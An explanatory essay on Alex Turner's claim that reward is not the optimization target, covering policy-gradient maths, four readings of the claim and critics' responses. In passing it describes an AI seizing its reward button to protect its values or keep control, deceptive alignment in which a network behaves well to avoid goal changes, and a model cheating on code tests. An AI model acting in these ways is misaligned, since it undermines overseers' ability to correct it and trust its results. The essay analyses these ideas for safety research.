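# "Reward is not the optimization target": weak and strong readings of the claim

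## The 2022 essay and the reinforcement learning it is about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. After the program acts, a training process scores the result with a number called the reward, then adjusts the program's settings to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Researchers have used the method to build programs that beat the best human players at backgammon and Go, and AI companies now use it to train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

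On 25 July 2022, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, published the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that people should not expect a system trained with reward to pursue reward. Readers have since interpreted the title in several ways, from nearly trivial claims to bold predictions, and much of the disagreement over it comes from these different readings. Telling them apart requires knowing what reward does during training.

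### Policy, reward, return

One of Turner's examples, a robot that puts away trash, illustrates the basic terms. The robot is the *agent*, the thing that acts, and the room, including the cans and the bin, is the *environment*. At each moment the agent faces some situation, or *state* (here, what its camera shows), and takes an *action* (a motor command). The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In modern systems it is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers called *weights*. The network takes in a state and outputs a probability for each available action, so the same camera image may lead the robot to grab 90% of the time and do something else the other 10%.

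The *reward signal* is the number that the training process assigns to behaviour, such as 1 when a human presses a button because a can has landed in the bin, and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one tidying session or one game of chess. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, often with later rewards given less weight. Training methods use the return because an action can contribute to a reward that comes much later, as when the robot drives to a can before lifting it.

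### The policy-gradient update

Turner's essay concerns above all one family of training methods, policy gradients, as he made explicit in a note he added in September 2023. Write π(a | s; θ) for the probability that a policy with weights θ takes action a in state s. After an episode the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, goes back over every step and changes the weights as follows:

θ ← θ + α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

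The last term is the gradient of the log-probability. It has one number per weight and gives the direction to change the weights to make the action just taken more likely in that state. G is the return that followed the action. The baseline b is a reference level, usually an estimate of the policy's average return from that state. The learning rate α is a small constant that sets the step size. When the return is above the baseline, the bracket is positive and the action becomes more likely; when it is below, the bracket is negative and the action becomes less likely.

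The rule comes from asking how to change θ so that the expected return goes up. Take the shortest possible case, an episode of one step in a single state. The expected reward is a sum over the available actions:

J(θ) = Σ π(a; θ) × r(a)

Only π depends on θ. The reward r(a) is a fixed number as far as the weights are concerned, so nobody has to differentiate it. Since ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, the gradient of the whole sum is

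∇J(θ) = Σ π(a; θ) × r(a) × ∇ log π(a; θ)

which is the average, over the policy's own choices, of reward times the gradient of the log-probability. The training process therefore never has to work out the full sum. It lets the policy act, multiplies the two quantities, and is right on average. With many steps the same argument holds with the return in place of r(a), and the probabilities with which the environment responds drop out, because they do not contain θ either.

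Subtracting the baseline does not change this average, because the probabilities always add up to one, so raising some of them lowers the others by the same total. *REINFORCE with baseline method*, a textbook section on the algorithm, says that any baseline works as long as it does not depend on the action, and that subtracting a baseline makes the gradient less noisy, which generally speeds up learning.

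A toy calculation illustrates both points. Suppose the robot has two actions, pick up the can (reward 1) or drive past (reward 0), and a single weight θ that sets the probability p of picking up through the logistic function. It starts at θ = 0, where p = 50%. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p when the robot picks up the can and −p when it drives past. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, picking up the can raises θ by 0.5 and p to about 62%, while driving past changes nothing because the reward is zero. The average step is 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, picking up the can raises θ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and driving past raises it by (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The average step is the same, but the step no longer depends on which action the robot happens to take.

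Reward appears once in the update, inside G, as a weight on the step. Multiplying every reward and the baseline by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. The policy, π(a | s; θ), takes a state and returns probabilities, with no separate input for reward. The robot needs no sensor that detects the button. If its developers froze the weights and deleted the reward code, it would act exactly as before. The update does not require designers to show the reward to the policy, though they can, as when a video game displays the score on the screen that the network receives as input, or when a prompt tells a language model how a grader will mark its answer.

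Some writers use "agent" for the whole learning system and others for the finished network, which causes confusion. The training algorithm changes the network's weights in the direction that raises expected return. The trained policy is the resulting function, and the dispute is about what that function aims at, if anything. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum post of December 2025, notes that an agent whose training has a cut-off continues to choose actions after deployment but no longer learns, while people never stop learning, so their learning and their choosing of actions happen at the same time and are easy to confuse.

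REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm in the family. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used descendant, replaces the bracketed term with an estimate of how much better the action was than expected, and limits how much one batch of experience can change the policy. Reward has the same role in both algorithms.

### Models, exploration and pretraining

Policy-gradient methods are *model-free*, meaning that the training process never predicts what the environment will do next. A *model-based* method also has a model, which predicts the next state and reward for any action the agent might take. The method plans by using the model to compare the predicted returns of possible courses of action and picking the best, as a chess program does when it searches many moves ahead. Such a planner uses predicted reward to choose each action, whereas the network above uses reward only in training.

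A model-free learner also depends heavily on *exploration*, trying actions whose results it has not yet seen, because the update can strengthen only what the policy has done. Suppose the trash robot could press the reward button, but its policy gives the necessary sequence of movements a probability of one in a billion per episode. Over a million episodes, the chance that it happens even once is about 0.1%, and until it happens no update favours it. A planner with a good model could find the button without ever having touched it, because the model would predict the reward. Every practical method must balance repeating what has worked against trying something else, and none tries everything, especially where some actions would break the robot.

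Developers of today's language models first *pretrain* a network only to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. They then usually train it on examples of helpful answers before applying reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the state is the prompt and the text produced so far, an action is the next fragment, and an episode is a complete answer or a long session of work with tools. The reward comes from human ratings, from a second network that imitates such ratings, or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs. The network therefore already represents a great deal before its first rewarded action, including information about reward from textbooks and forum threads. Turner's robot, by contrast, learns about trash first and about the button later. He mentioned starting from a pretrained language model in one sentence of the essay, as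 a change he had not yet tried to analyse.

### What Turner was reacting to

The essay begins with the definition that opens the field's standard textbook, which says reinforcement learning is learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This can be read as a description of the problem the field tries to solve. Turner thought many people, including the textbook's authors, also read it as a description of what a capable trained policy would try to do. In an appendix he collected similar lines from widely cited surveys, one of which gives the agent the "job" of finding a policy that maximizes long-run reinforcement. Steve Byrnes, another safety researcher, had remarked earlier that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk" as though these agents plan for future reward. Turner thought instead that such talk reflected a real but mistaken belief, which he said he had held himself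 throughout his doctorate on reinforcement learning.

He also credited an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with the observation that reward optimizes an agent in training without the agent necessarily optimizing for reward. He said his own essay goes further, because he doubted that reward should be seen as encoding a goal at all. The idea developed in conversations with his fellow researcher Quintin Pope.

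Turner has since named a second provocation, which the essay does not mention. In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was drawing great attention with *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 18, Yudkowsky argues that a signal generated by humans is not reliable evidence that the system did what they wanted, because the system can also get a high signal by deceiving or replacing them. He concludes that a powerful AI that strongly optimized such a signal would be lethal even if training had worked perfectly. In item 19, he extends the point to any goal that consists of sense data and reward, and describes the AI killing everyone to keep permanent control of its reward button.

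As Turner tells it, prominent people at the time forecast catastrophe from reward-maximizing AI as though the definition of reinforcement learning guaranteed such an AI. He counted Yudkowsky's list among the examples, and felt that he had to object because nobody else had. But the list does not fit that description neatly. In item 16, Yudkowsky denied that hard training on an exact loss function (a score that training pushes down, as it pushes reward up) produces an AI that pursues that function. He cited humans as evidence, saying that evolution selected them for reproductive fitness but they do not pursue it.

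### Reward as a chisel

Turner replaced the textbook's picture with one in which reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it changes the network. He thought the word "reward" itself did harm, because in ordinary English a reward is something one enjoys and wants, and he proposed replacing it with "cognition-updater" for the length of the argument.

His first illustration is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, which sets off *credit assignment*, the process that identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. (In the policy-gradient update, the gradient does this by picking out the weights that affected the actions taken.) The strengthened thoughts might be that it will be fun to see the friends, that the pizza shop is close by, that one has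 ordered and should now take out one's wallet, and that a slice in front of a hungry person goes in the mouth. None of these thoughts is about reward, and reward does not create thoughts about itself for credit assignment to strengthen.

Turner then supposed that the diner had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be and how eating it was sure to activate the brain's reward circuitry. Credit assignment would strengthen those thoughts too, and over time the diner would more often act for the sake of reward. Turner called this a path to *wireheading*, which means getting reward by acting directly on the mechanism that produces it. He added in a footnote that the ordinary thoughts about the shop and the food would still receive their share of the credit. The path ends in what he called a *reward optimizer*, an agent that gets much reward and reliably prefers reward without the task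 to the task without reward. In the pizza case, it would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

The effect of an update depends on what the network already contains. In Turner's example, someone who already runs away from wolves meets a bear, and one fright is enough to produce a habit of running from large furry animals because the person already has the relevant concepts. He first wrote that reward in policy-gradient methods strengthens the computations that came before it, but corrected the essay in November 2022 because this does not hold in general. The revised wording, which is closer to the policy-gradient formula, is that training uses reward to give more weight to certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations. He also conceded that phrases such as "be more likely to eat pizza" are English descriptions of changes to a network's weights, which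 may not translate neatly into human concepts.

Turner returned to the trash robot, now with a human who presses the cognition-updater button each time a piece of trash goes into the can. He supposed that while the robot works, the activity in its network mostly concerns the room and the trash, so the button strengthens rules like "if something that looks like trash is in the middle of the view, grab it". Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button, consider pressing it itself, and predict that this would strengthen its tendency to press again. In Turner's view, this prediction gives the robot no motive to press the button, because its past updates strengthened decisions about trash and never a decision made for the sake of the button. Pope pointed to a different motive. Such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent updates to its values that it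 would not endorse, and he classed this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

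## Four readings of the claim

Turner's trash robot is one imagined machine, but the title of his essay is a general statement, and people who argue over it have taken it to mean at least four different things:

- Definition reading: nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the trained policy's goal.
- Optimality reading: policies trained in realistic settings do not get the most reward possible.
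- Terminal-goal reading: reward is not usually what a trained policy primarily wants for its own sake.
- Not-learned reading: training is unlikely to produce policies that seek reward at all.

Turner uses none of these names. The readings are ordered roughly from the most cautious to the boldest. The optimality reading concerns how much reward a policy collects, while the others concern what the policy aims at.

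"Wants" is a loose word for a neural network, so here a policy wants a result if its choices keep leading to it when circumstances change. It wants the result *terminally* if it would still choose that result when nothing further came of it, and *instrumentally* if it chooses the result as a means to something else. A person who works only to pay the rent wants wages instrumentally. *Reward-seeking* means choosing actions because they will probably bring reward, whether the policy wants reward terminally or instrumentally.

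### What each reading adds

On the definition reading, the fact that the training algorithm raises expected return does not necessarily mean that the finished policy aims at it. In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes wrote that he would have softened Turner's claim in this way, from the agent "won't" try to maximize reward to it "won't necessarily" try. Max H (2023), in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, made a similar change, writing that running a policy trained with current methods "does not necessarily result in" a system that acts to maximize the reward function. Max H found this version more obviously true but less interesting.

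The optimality reading concerns how much reward a policy gets rather than what goals it has. On this reading, the claim is that training produces policies that score lower than the best possible policy in the same environment. Someone can accept this and still believe that every trained policy wants reward, since a chess player who badly wants to win can still lose.

The terminal-goal reading is a prediction about what trained networks are like, with three qualifications. It is compatible with a minority of policies caring about reward above all else ("not usually"), many policies caring about it a little ("primarily"), and many pursuing it hard as a means to some other end ("for its own sake").

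On the not-learned reading, training hardly ever produces a policy that chooses actions for the sake of reward, whatever its reason for seeking reward and however weak its interest in it.

The word "reward" is also ambiguous. A commenter on Max H's post sorted the possible claims by three distinctions: whether "reward" means the reward function the designers wrote or the number it outputs, whether the AI has an explicit goal or merely behaves as if it were maximizing, and whether the claim covers only current AI or AI at any scale. The commenter took Turner's main point to be that an AI, however intelligent it becomes, will not in general rewrite its reward code to output the largest possible number. The commenter agreed with that, but was less sure that a scaled-up AI would never explicitly value the original reward function. Max H replied that both claims seemed likely for systems up to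 about human level, but not necessarily beyond it.

### What Turner wrote

Different passages of *Reward is not the optimization target* support different readings. Turner argues for the definition reading throughout, for instance by pointing out that the pleasant associations of the English word "reward" are no reason to think a trained agent will terminally value it. He comes closest to the optimality reading when he predicts that "you're not going to get an outer-objective-maximizer", meaning an agent that maximizes the reward function as its designers specified it. Some learning methods have been proven to eventually find the best policy, but Turner thinks these proofs have no bearing on real agents, which cannot try every action and survive.

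His main forecast is that deep reinforcement learning agents (those whose policy is a neural network) "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". "Intrinsically" here means for its own sake, and the forecast excludes only policies that value reward both intrinsically and primarily. It allows for a policy that values reward a little for its own sake, or one that spends most of its effort collecting reward in order to get something else.

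The phrase "will not" is firmer than "not usually", but Turner hedges it heavily elsewhere. He uses "probably won't" in the heading of the passage that defends the forecast, and near the end he grants that reward "can be an agent's optimization target". He expects generally intelligent agents to have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward", though he says he holds the model behind that expectation weakly. He writes that "we definitely can't rule out" agents that value reward strongly, because some humans seem to. He objects only to treating this as the default outcome. The terminal-goal reading is the forecast with these hedges included.

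His term *reward optimizer* is more exact. It means an agent that gets much reward and reliably prefers it to the task. He adds that an agent can qualify without representing reward anywhere in its network or searching for ways to get it. The definition is therefore a test of choices, which makes it easier to apply than a claim about inner values. But an agent might reliably prefer reward to the task because reward is useful to it, and so pass the test without valuing reward for its own sake.

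Another difficulty is what "reliably" covers. In a footnote, Turner says he thinks that most people, offered either a pizza that gives no pleasure or the pleasure with no pizza, would take the pleasure unless they needed the calories. If pleasure stands in for reward, most people are reward optimizers about pizza, although Turner thinks they mainly value other things. He says he doesn't know how pleasure and the brain's reward signal are related, so the comparison may fail. If it holds, "reliably" has to mean across many kinds of choice, and an experiment with a single temptation could not show that an agent is a reward optimizer.

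Turner came close to the not-learned reading in several places. He wrote that a sufficiently reflective AI "probably won't seek the reward button on its own", and that he saw no strong reason to focus on the reward-optimizer hypothesis. In an early version of the essay he went further, stating flatly that agents that do not think about reward before they get it will not become reward optimizers, because credit assignment would have no reward-related computation to strengthen. He later replaced this with a milder passage, in which a new motive built around predicted reward is "only one possible direction of value formation".

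Even the early sentence was conditional, and it concerned reward optimizers, a narrower class than policies with some interest in reward. In the discussion under the essay, Turner wrote, "I'm not saying the AI won't care about reward at all." He expected reward to be a secondary value. He also agreed with a critic that a sufficiently intelligent policy would have the concept of reward, and would think about reward a lot if it was deceiving its trainers. So he never fully held the not-learned reading, though a reader who remembered the title and the button passage could easily think he did.

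Olli Järviniemi noticed how easily this happens. He had praised the essay in a review for showing that reward is not by definition the target. He later added that a casual reader of his review could conclude that reward-seeking is unlikely, which he had not claimed and did not believe. He thought various forms of it were very likely, and gave the example of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an AI model from Anthropic that cheated on the automatic tests of its code.

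### Turner's restatement in December 2025

Behaviour of that kind led people to ask Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) answered by splitting his 2022 essay into three claims. The first is that reward is by definition not the optimization target. The second is that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings. The third, an empirical claim, is that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize the reward signal. He acknowledged that the essay had distinguished only two claims and that he should have listed the definitional one separately, since he had made it throughout.

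Turner's definitional claim is the definition reading. His empirical claim is the terminal-goal reading, because he says he means systems that primarily try to optimize the reward function for its own sake. He limits the empirical claim to policy-gradient training.

The claim about what reward functions represent matches none of the four readings, because it concerns the designers' numbers and not the policy. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Turner thinks that most practitioners treat reward this way, as if a reward of 1 for a binned can meant that a binned can is worth 1. His main counterexample is *reward shaping*, in which designers give extra reward for intermediate steps to steer training. They might give the trash robot 0.1 for touching a can, though nobody values a touched can.

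This point about reward functions would hold whatever goal the trained robot ended up pursuing, but in 2022 Turner concluded from it that reward is "not an optimization target at all". In the restatement, he writes that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI", which is close to the definition reading.

Neither the optimality reading nor the not-learned reading appears among the three claims. Turner has moved away from the not-learned reading and now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still forecasts that ordinary training will not produce it. He also says that the definitional claim and the claim about reward functions would still hold even if reinforcement learning did produce a reward optimizer.

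In replies to the restatement, one reader separated a "weak" reward optimizer, which does things that would earn a high score from an untampered reward function, from a "true" one, which would overwrite the score itself. This reader often says that training makes AI want reward, but means only the weak kind, and had the impression that nobody expects an AI to care about literal reward. Another reader found it quite plausible that AIs would, and thought that many people would directly stimulate their own reward systems if they reliably could. The first reader therefore saw little need to defend Turner's empirical claim, while the second thought it was quite possibly false.

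### The robot and the button

Suppose the trained robot earns 30 button presses an hour by binning cans, and each press gives a reward of 1. It then learns how the button works and could press it once a second, or 3,600 times an hour. The experimenter now offers it Turner's choice between binning a can while the button is disconnected and pressing the working button but leaving the can on the floor.

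The definition reading makes no prediction about the choice. To refute it, someone would need to show that any policy produced by reinforcement learning aims at reward by definition. A thousand robots rushing to the button would not show this, because they would only be evidence of what training did in those cases.

On the optimality reading, the robot gets fewer than 3,600 presses an hour. This is true of a robot that keeps tidying for its 30 presses, and also of one that wants presses above everything but is too clumsy to manage more than 1,000. Evidence that trained robots generally find the most rewarding strategy available, including strategies that never occurred in training, would count against this reading.

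Someone who holds the terminal-goal reading expects most such robots to put the can in the bin. Some might still seize the button for the reason Pope gave, to stop the human from changing their values. An experimenter could remove that motive by freezing the weights and telling the robot that presses no longer change anything. A robot that guarded the button only to protect its values would then lose interest in it, while one that wants presses for their own sake would keep seeking them. The reading fails if most robots choose the press in many different situations and keep choosing it when it has no further effect.

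Suppose a robot tips out the bin and puts the same cans back, earning a press for each. This would not refute the terminal-goal reading, because the robot may only want cans to land in the bin. The behavior is *specification gaming*, scoring well by an unintended route, and Turner thinks readers have mistaken it for evidence against his claim.

On the not-learned reading, robots hardly ever take presses into account. Suppose the robot finds out that today the human will press only for cans from the kitchen. If it goes on collecting cans as before, its behavior is consistent with the reading. The reading is wrong if many robots head for the kitchen because of the presses, whatever they want the presses for. The test needs to change what the robot believes about the presses because a robot might prefer to tidy in front of the human merely because training strengthened that habit, without any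 expectation about the button.

Researchers have started to build tests of roughly this kind for language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to measure which authority a model serves. To check the method on models where the answer was known, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. They gave the model documents in which the three had conflicting preferences, told it to act for one of them, and kept only the runs that ended as that authority preferred. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared as its own goal, and trained on the rewritten runs.

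The researchers deliberately gave these three models their goals, so the models are not evidence of how often ordinary training produces reward-seeking. Their purpose is to test whether the instrument works. If a working instrument found that ordinarily trained models follow the grader's wishes over the user's, that would cast serious doubt on the not-learned reading, but not yet on the terminal-goal reading, because a model may please a grader as a means to something else.

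In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes (2025) made a contrary prediction about model-based agents, as distinct from the policy-gradient robot. He argued that if programmers connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall, they will generally get an AI that wants someone to press it, much as a few doses of an addictive drug leave a person or an animal wanting more. Byrnes thinks that his argument and Turner's are both correct. On his account, Turner denies that every advanced AI must want the button, while he himself claims that developers can make one that does. That reconciles Byrnes with the definition reading. If the terminal-goal reading were extended to model-based agents, Byrnes's AI would count against it, unless the AI wanted the press and did not care about the number that the press sends.

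### Why the weaker readings do not imply the stronger ones

The stronger readings imply the weaker ones. The not-learned reading implies the terminal-goal reading, because if training hardly ever produces reward-seeking of any sort, it hardly ever produces policies whose primary goal is reward for its own sake. The terminal-goal reading implies the definition reading, because if most trained policies lack that goal, having it cannot be part of what reinforcement learning means.

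Neither step works in reverse. If every robot ever trained turned out to love the button and press it constantly, people would have learned this by experiment and not from a definition, so the definition reading would still be true and the other three would be false. A robot might also want clean floors but work for presses all day because it knows that its owners scrap robots with few presses. If most robots were like this, the terminal-goal reading would be true and the not-learned reading false.

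Neither the optimality reading nor the terminal-goal reading implies the other. The clumsy robot's terminal goal is reward, in the form of button presses, but it gets less reward than it could. If the button is locked in a cupboard, a robot that bins every can the moment it appears gets the most reward possible in that room, and it may not care about presses at all.

| Reading | Closest wording in the 2022 essay | Counterpart in the 2025 restatement | What the button robot does | What would refute it |
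|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The English word "reward" is no reason to think that agents terminally value it | Definitional claim | No prediction | A proof that reinforcement learning, by its meaning, yields policies that aim at reward |
| Optimality | "You're not going to get an outer-objective-maximizer" | None | Gets fewer than 3,600 presses an hour | Trained robots generally find the most rewarding strategy, even one they never tried in training |
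| Terminal-goal | Agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal" | Empirical claim | Usually bins the can; may seek presses a little, or as a means | Most robots prefer the press to the can, even when nothing further comes of the press |
| Not-learned | None in full; a reflective AI "probably won't seek the reward button on its own" comes nearest | None | Ignores news about which cans will earn a press | Robots often change what they do in order to get presses, from any motive |

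## Reward is not the policy's goal by definition

Few of the researchers who argued with Turner in the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target* denied the definition reading. Most complained that they already knew it. Richard Ngo said he had already come to a similar view, but he thought Turner had stated it far too strongly and overestimated how many people had missed it. Chris van Merwijk thought that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already made the basic point. Turner replied that people who said they knew it kept reasoning as if they did not.

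### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Ngo disliked the essay's title because it implies that there is only one optimization target. He separates the learning algorithm's target, which is expected return, from the policy's target, which is whatever the trained network steers towards, if anything. He avoids the phrase "the agent's target" because it could mean either. Ngo predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers to questions phrased this way.

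The toy robot with one weight shows how much the two targets can differ. It chose between picking up a can (reward 1) and driving past (reward 0). Suppose training has raised θ to 4.6, where the robot picks up the can 99% of the time. The developers then freeze θ and swap the rewards, so that driving past gives 1 and picking up the can gives 0. The robot still picks up the can 99% of the time, and its average reward drops from 0.99 to 0.01.

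If the developers unfreeze θ and train without a baseline, θ stays the same until the robot happens to drive past, which takes 100 attempts on average. That one rewarded action lowers θ by 0.99, which reduces the probability of picking up to about 97%, and later updates lower it further. The algorithm slowly follows the new rewards, but the policy itself never followed rewards. One such case is enough to prove that reward is not the policy's goal by definition, because a definition allows no exceptions.

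A sceptic could reply that this robot is too simple to have goals and that a capable network would behave differently. The sceptic may be right, but that is a prediction about what training does to capable networks, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "reinforcement learning".

Ngo compared the two targets to those of evolution and the organisms it produces. Biologists speak of evolution optimizing for *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, including through relatives. Ngo called it an important insight that humans do not pursue this fitness, which Yudkowsky's list had also noted. But he thought it unhelpful to conclude that the biologists don't understand evolution, and he accused Turner of drawing that kind of conclusion about reinforcement learning researchers.

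Turner had used the same comparison in the essay for a different purpose. He imagined a critic pointing out that training selects agents for high reward, and replied that this reasoning would wrongly predict that evolution, which selected for genetic fitness, produced creatures that optimize for it. He was arguing against the general rule that selecting for something produces an optimizer of that thing, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. The comparison does not show how often selecting on reward produces a policy that seeks reward, which is what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wanted to discuss.

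Turner also disagreed with a colleague who told him that reinforcement learning is about finding optimal policies. He thought this focus was left over from when problems were small enough for a program to keep a table of every state and find the best policy in reasonable time. A policy-gradient update only moves the weights a small step toward higher expected reward. "Target" is therefore a loose word even for the algorithm, because it describes the direction of the updates, which may never reach the maximum.

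### Reinforcement schedule or utility function

In Ngo's distinction, reward is still the target of something, whereas Turner doubts that a reward function encodes a goal at all. He calls it a reinforcement schedule rather than a utility function, meaning that it determines when training strengthens or weakens what the network has been doing.

The mathematics seems at first to count against "Reward is not the optimization target". In the one-step case, the expected reward J(θ) = Σ π(a; θ) × r(a) is the formula for expected utility, with r as the utility. Rewards also behave like utilities when they are shifted or rescaled. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change any preference between gambles, and doing either to the rewards does not change the direction of the average gradient.

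A utility function gives a value to every outcome, including those that never occur in training, but a reward changes the weights only when the training process delivers it. Suppose one reward function gives the trash robot a reward of 1 for each can in the bin, and another does the same but adds a million for throwing a can out of the window. If the robot never throws a can out of the window during training, both functions produce the same rewards and updates and, given the same random draws, identical weights. They still differ as utility functions, since the second ranks one can out of the window above 999,999 cans in the bin. Turner drew a similar distinction in the discussion, between a reward function as an abstract mathematical object and the reinforcement events that happen in training.

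Reward shaping also gives Turner some support, since designers use it to reward steps that they do not value in themselves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy generalize this point in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They write that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means, and that human beliefs about the best means distort the result. This helps Turner only partly, because on their account a reward function still expresses human goals, though inaccurately. A designer can reasonably call her reward function a rough statement of what she wants, provided she doesn't assume the network will share those goals.

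Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, defended describing reward as an objective. He said that reward functions are often structured as objectives, and that anyone with access to AIXI could build a reward maximizer directly. (AIXI is a theoretical agent that plans for the highest expected reward and that no real computer could run.) Turner accepted AIXI and other hard-coded planners as exceptions, but he did not expect anyone to build general AI that way. The two positions are compatible because a planner that searches for the actions with the highest total reward uses the reward function as an objective, while policy-gradient training uses the same function as a schedule for reinforcing actions.

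Van Merwijk asked Turner to compare two statements. In the first, a reward function is an objective function, but it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations already in the model, and it does not encode the model's goal. The second differs only in denying that a reward function is an objective function. Van Merwijk could not see what the denial added. People holding either view would predict that the frozen robot keeps picking up cans after the swap and expect identical weights from the two reward functions above, and no experiment on a network could show which view was right.

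Turner answered that the word "objective" fails to convey how reward works, and he compared using it to calling a blue cake red. In a much later reply, van Merwijk wrote that "objective" is too loosely defined for the comparison to hold, and that a criterion for reinforcing computations fits his own definition of the word. He had earlier argued for keeping the word because people can think of a selection process as having an objective that it pursues imperfectly, and because designers usually have some task in mind when they write a reward function.

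Hubinger and colleagues use "base objective" for the quantity that training optimizes and "mesa-objective" for the goal of a trained network that is itself an optimizer. The forum post *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* argues that a mesa-objective cannot "agree" with a base objective at all, which comes close to Turner's view that the two are different types of thing. The post adds that this observation matters little for solving the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that does what people want. Van Merwijk could have said that Turner's objection to the word "objective" also matters little for solving that problem.

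The choice of word may still affect which questions people ask, since anyone who thinks of reward as an objective is likely to ask what would happen if an AI maximized it. Turner wanted people to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and to work on building good thinking within the agent. Ngo partly agreed. He had already written that the most extreme ways of scoring well matter less than people think, because they won't come up in training, and that an objective function is a powerful tool because samples drawn from it shape the agent's motivations. But he thought Turner had overcorrected, since improving the reward function is one of the few ways developers can influence how an agent thinks.

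Turner replied that he had "relatively little idea" how to improve a reward function in that sense, because nobody knows which rewards produce which thinking. Ngo said we can suspect that rewarding agents for lying makes them less honest without knowing the whole mapping from rewards to thinking. Turner agreed, and said he doubted only the more speculative idea that "amplified" rewards, in which the people judging an AI get help from other AI systems, would produce better thinking. Once they discussed specific cases, little of their disagreement depended on whether reward is an objective.

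### Who made the point first

The 2019 paper is about *mesa-optimization*, where a trained network is itself an optimizer. Its vocabulary separates the training process from the network. Hubinger told Turner that the paper is "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent that really optimizes a specified reward function. He added that alignment researchers had engaged heavily with the idea since then, and that most serious ones understood it. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, before Turner's essay, he discussed how a trained model's goals could differ from the goals people used to select it.

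An even closer precedent, raised in the comments, is K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which has a section called "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". Drexler distinguishes the learning system from the agents it produces, and writes that rewards "serve not as sources of value to agents, but as signals that guide training", which is the definition reading almost word for word. Hubinger and colleagues thank Drexler for feedback on their drafts, so the earlier writers knew one another.

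Turner had credited the 2019 paper *Utility ≠ Reward* in his essay, but he did not think it contained his main point. After skimming it again, he said that it consistently calls reward functions "objectives" and argues mostly from what training selects for. He was asking what each update does to the computations inside the network, and he wanted to see any earlier explanation of that. He said he would consider his points less novel if he found several such comments that did not derive from his own work, but he could remember only one, by Wei Dai.

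Van Merwijk replied that the mechanism was "completely core" to the paper's account of deception. In that account, a network has a goal that its trainers did not intend, understands how training works, and behaves well so that training will not change its goal. Because the behaviour scores well, each update strengthens the network as it is, including the unintended goal. This account would make no sense if reward automatically became the network's goal. Van Merwijk claimed only that he and his co-authors had understood the mechanism, not that the paper had explained it well. Turner accepted this but still thought he would not have written the paper that way himself.

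Van Merwijk also had a theory about why the dispute arose. One person explains an idea. A second doesn't understand the explanation, works out the idea alone, writes a new explanation and concludes that the first one never contained the idea. A third person then has the same trouble with the second explanation. Van Merwijk thought Turner was the second person, and pointed out that, by Turner's own account, people kept making the mistake after hearing Turner's version.

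Järviniemi's review of the essay fits this theory well. He first met the idea through the 2019 paper and its popularizations and could "parrot back" the terms, but he understood it only when he read Turner some months later. This counts in favour of Turner's explanation, at least for one reader, but it is not evidence that the idea was new. Turner later reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, was pleasantly surprised by it, and concluded that at least some people had understood these points before him.

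On the definition reading, the critics have the better case, and Drexler's wording comes close to what Turner said he could not find. But his claim about reinforcement schedules does not appear in the 2019 paper, where reward functions are still objectives.

### Granting the point and then forgetting it

Turner had a second reply, which would hold even if everyone had already known the point. He thought Ngo counted people as understanding that reward is not the optimization target if they admitted it when pressed, whereas his own test was whether they kept saying things that contradict it. Much later he again described people who know that a trained system's goals can differ from its training objective but have not revised their other beliefs to match. When someone points out a mistake, he said, they can cite the part of their beliefs that is correct.

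Turner offered two examples from private conversations. A senior researcher made the mistake when asked what a particular training scenario would produce, and acknowledged it. Another respected researcher seemed to make it some time after discussing the essay with him. Turner named neither person, so nobody else can check whether they assumed that reward is the policy's goal by definition or made a forecast that he disagreed with.

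Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, partly agreed with Turner. Shah also often had to explain the point. He thought his listeners understood it but had not applied it in some of their other reasoning. Ngo had asked whether the essay led to any specific disagreement with a threat model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had recently published. Turner had considered searching her post for disagreements but decided against it, because he thought people would be less defensive if he offered a new way of seeing the problem. Shah said he disagreed somewhat with Cotra, for reasons similar to Turner's. He was less sure that calling reward a base objective was wrong, though he thought he might agree once he understood what Turner meant.

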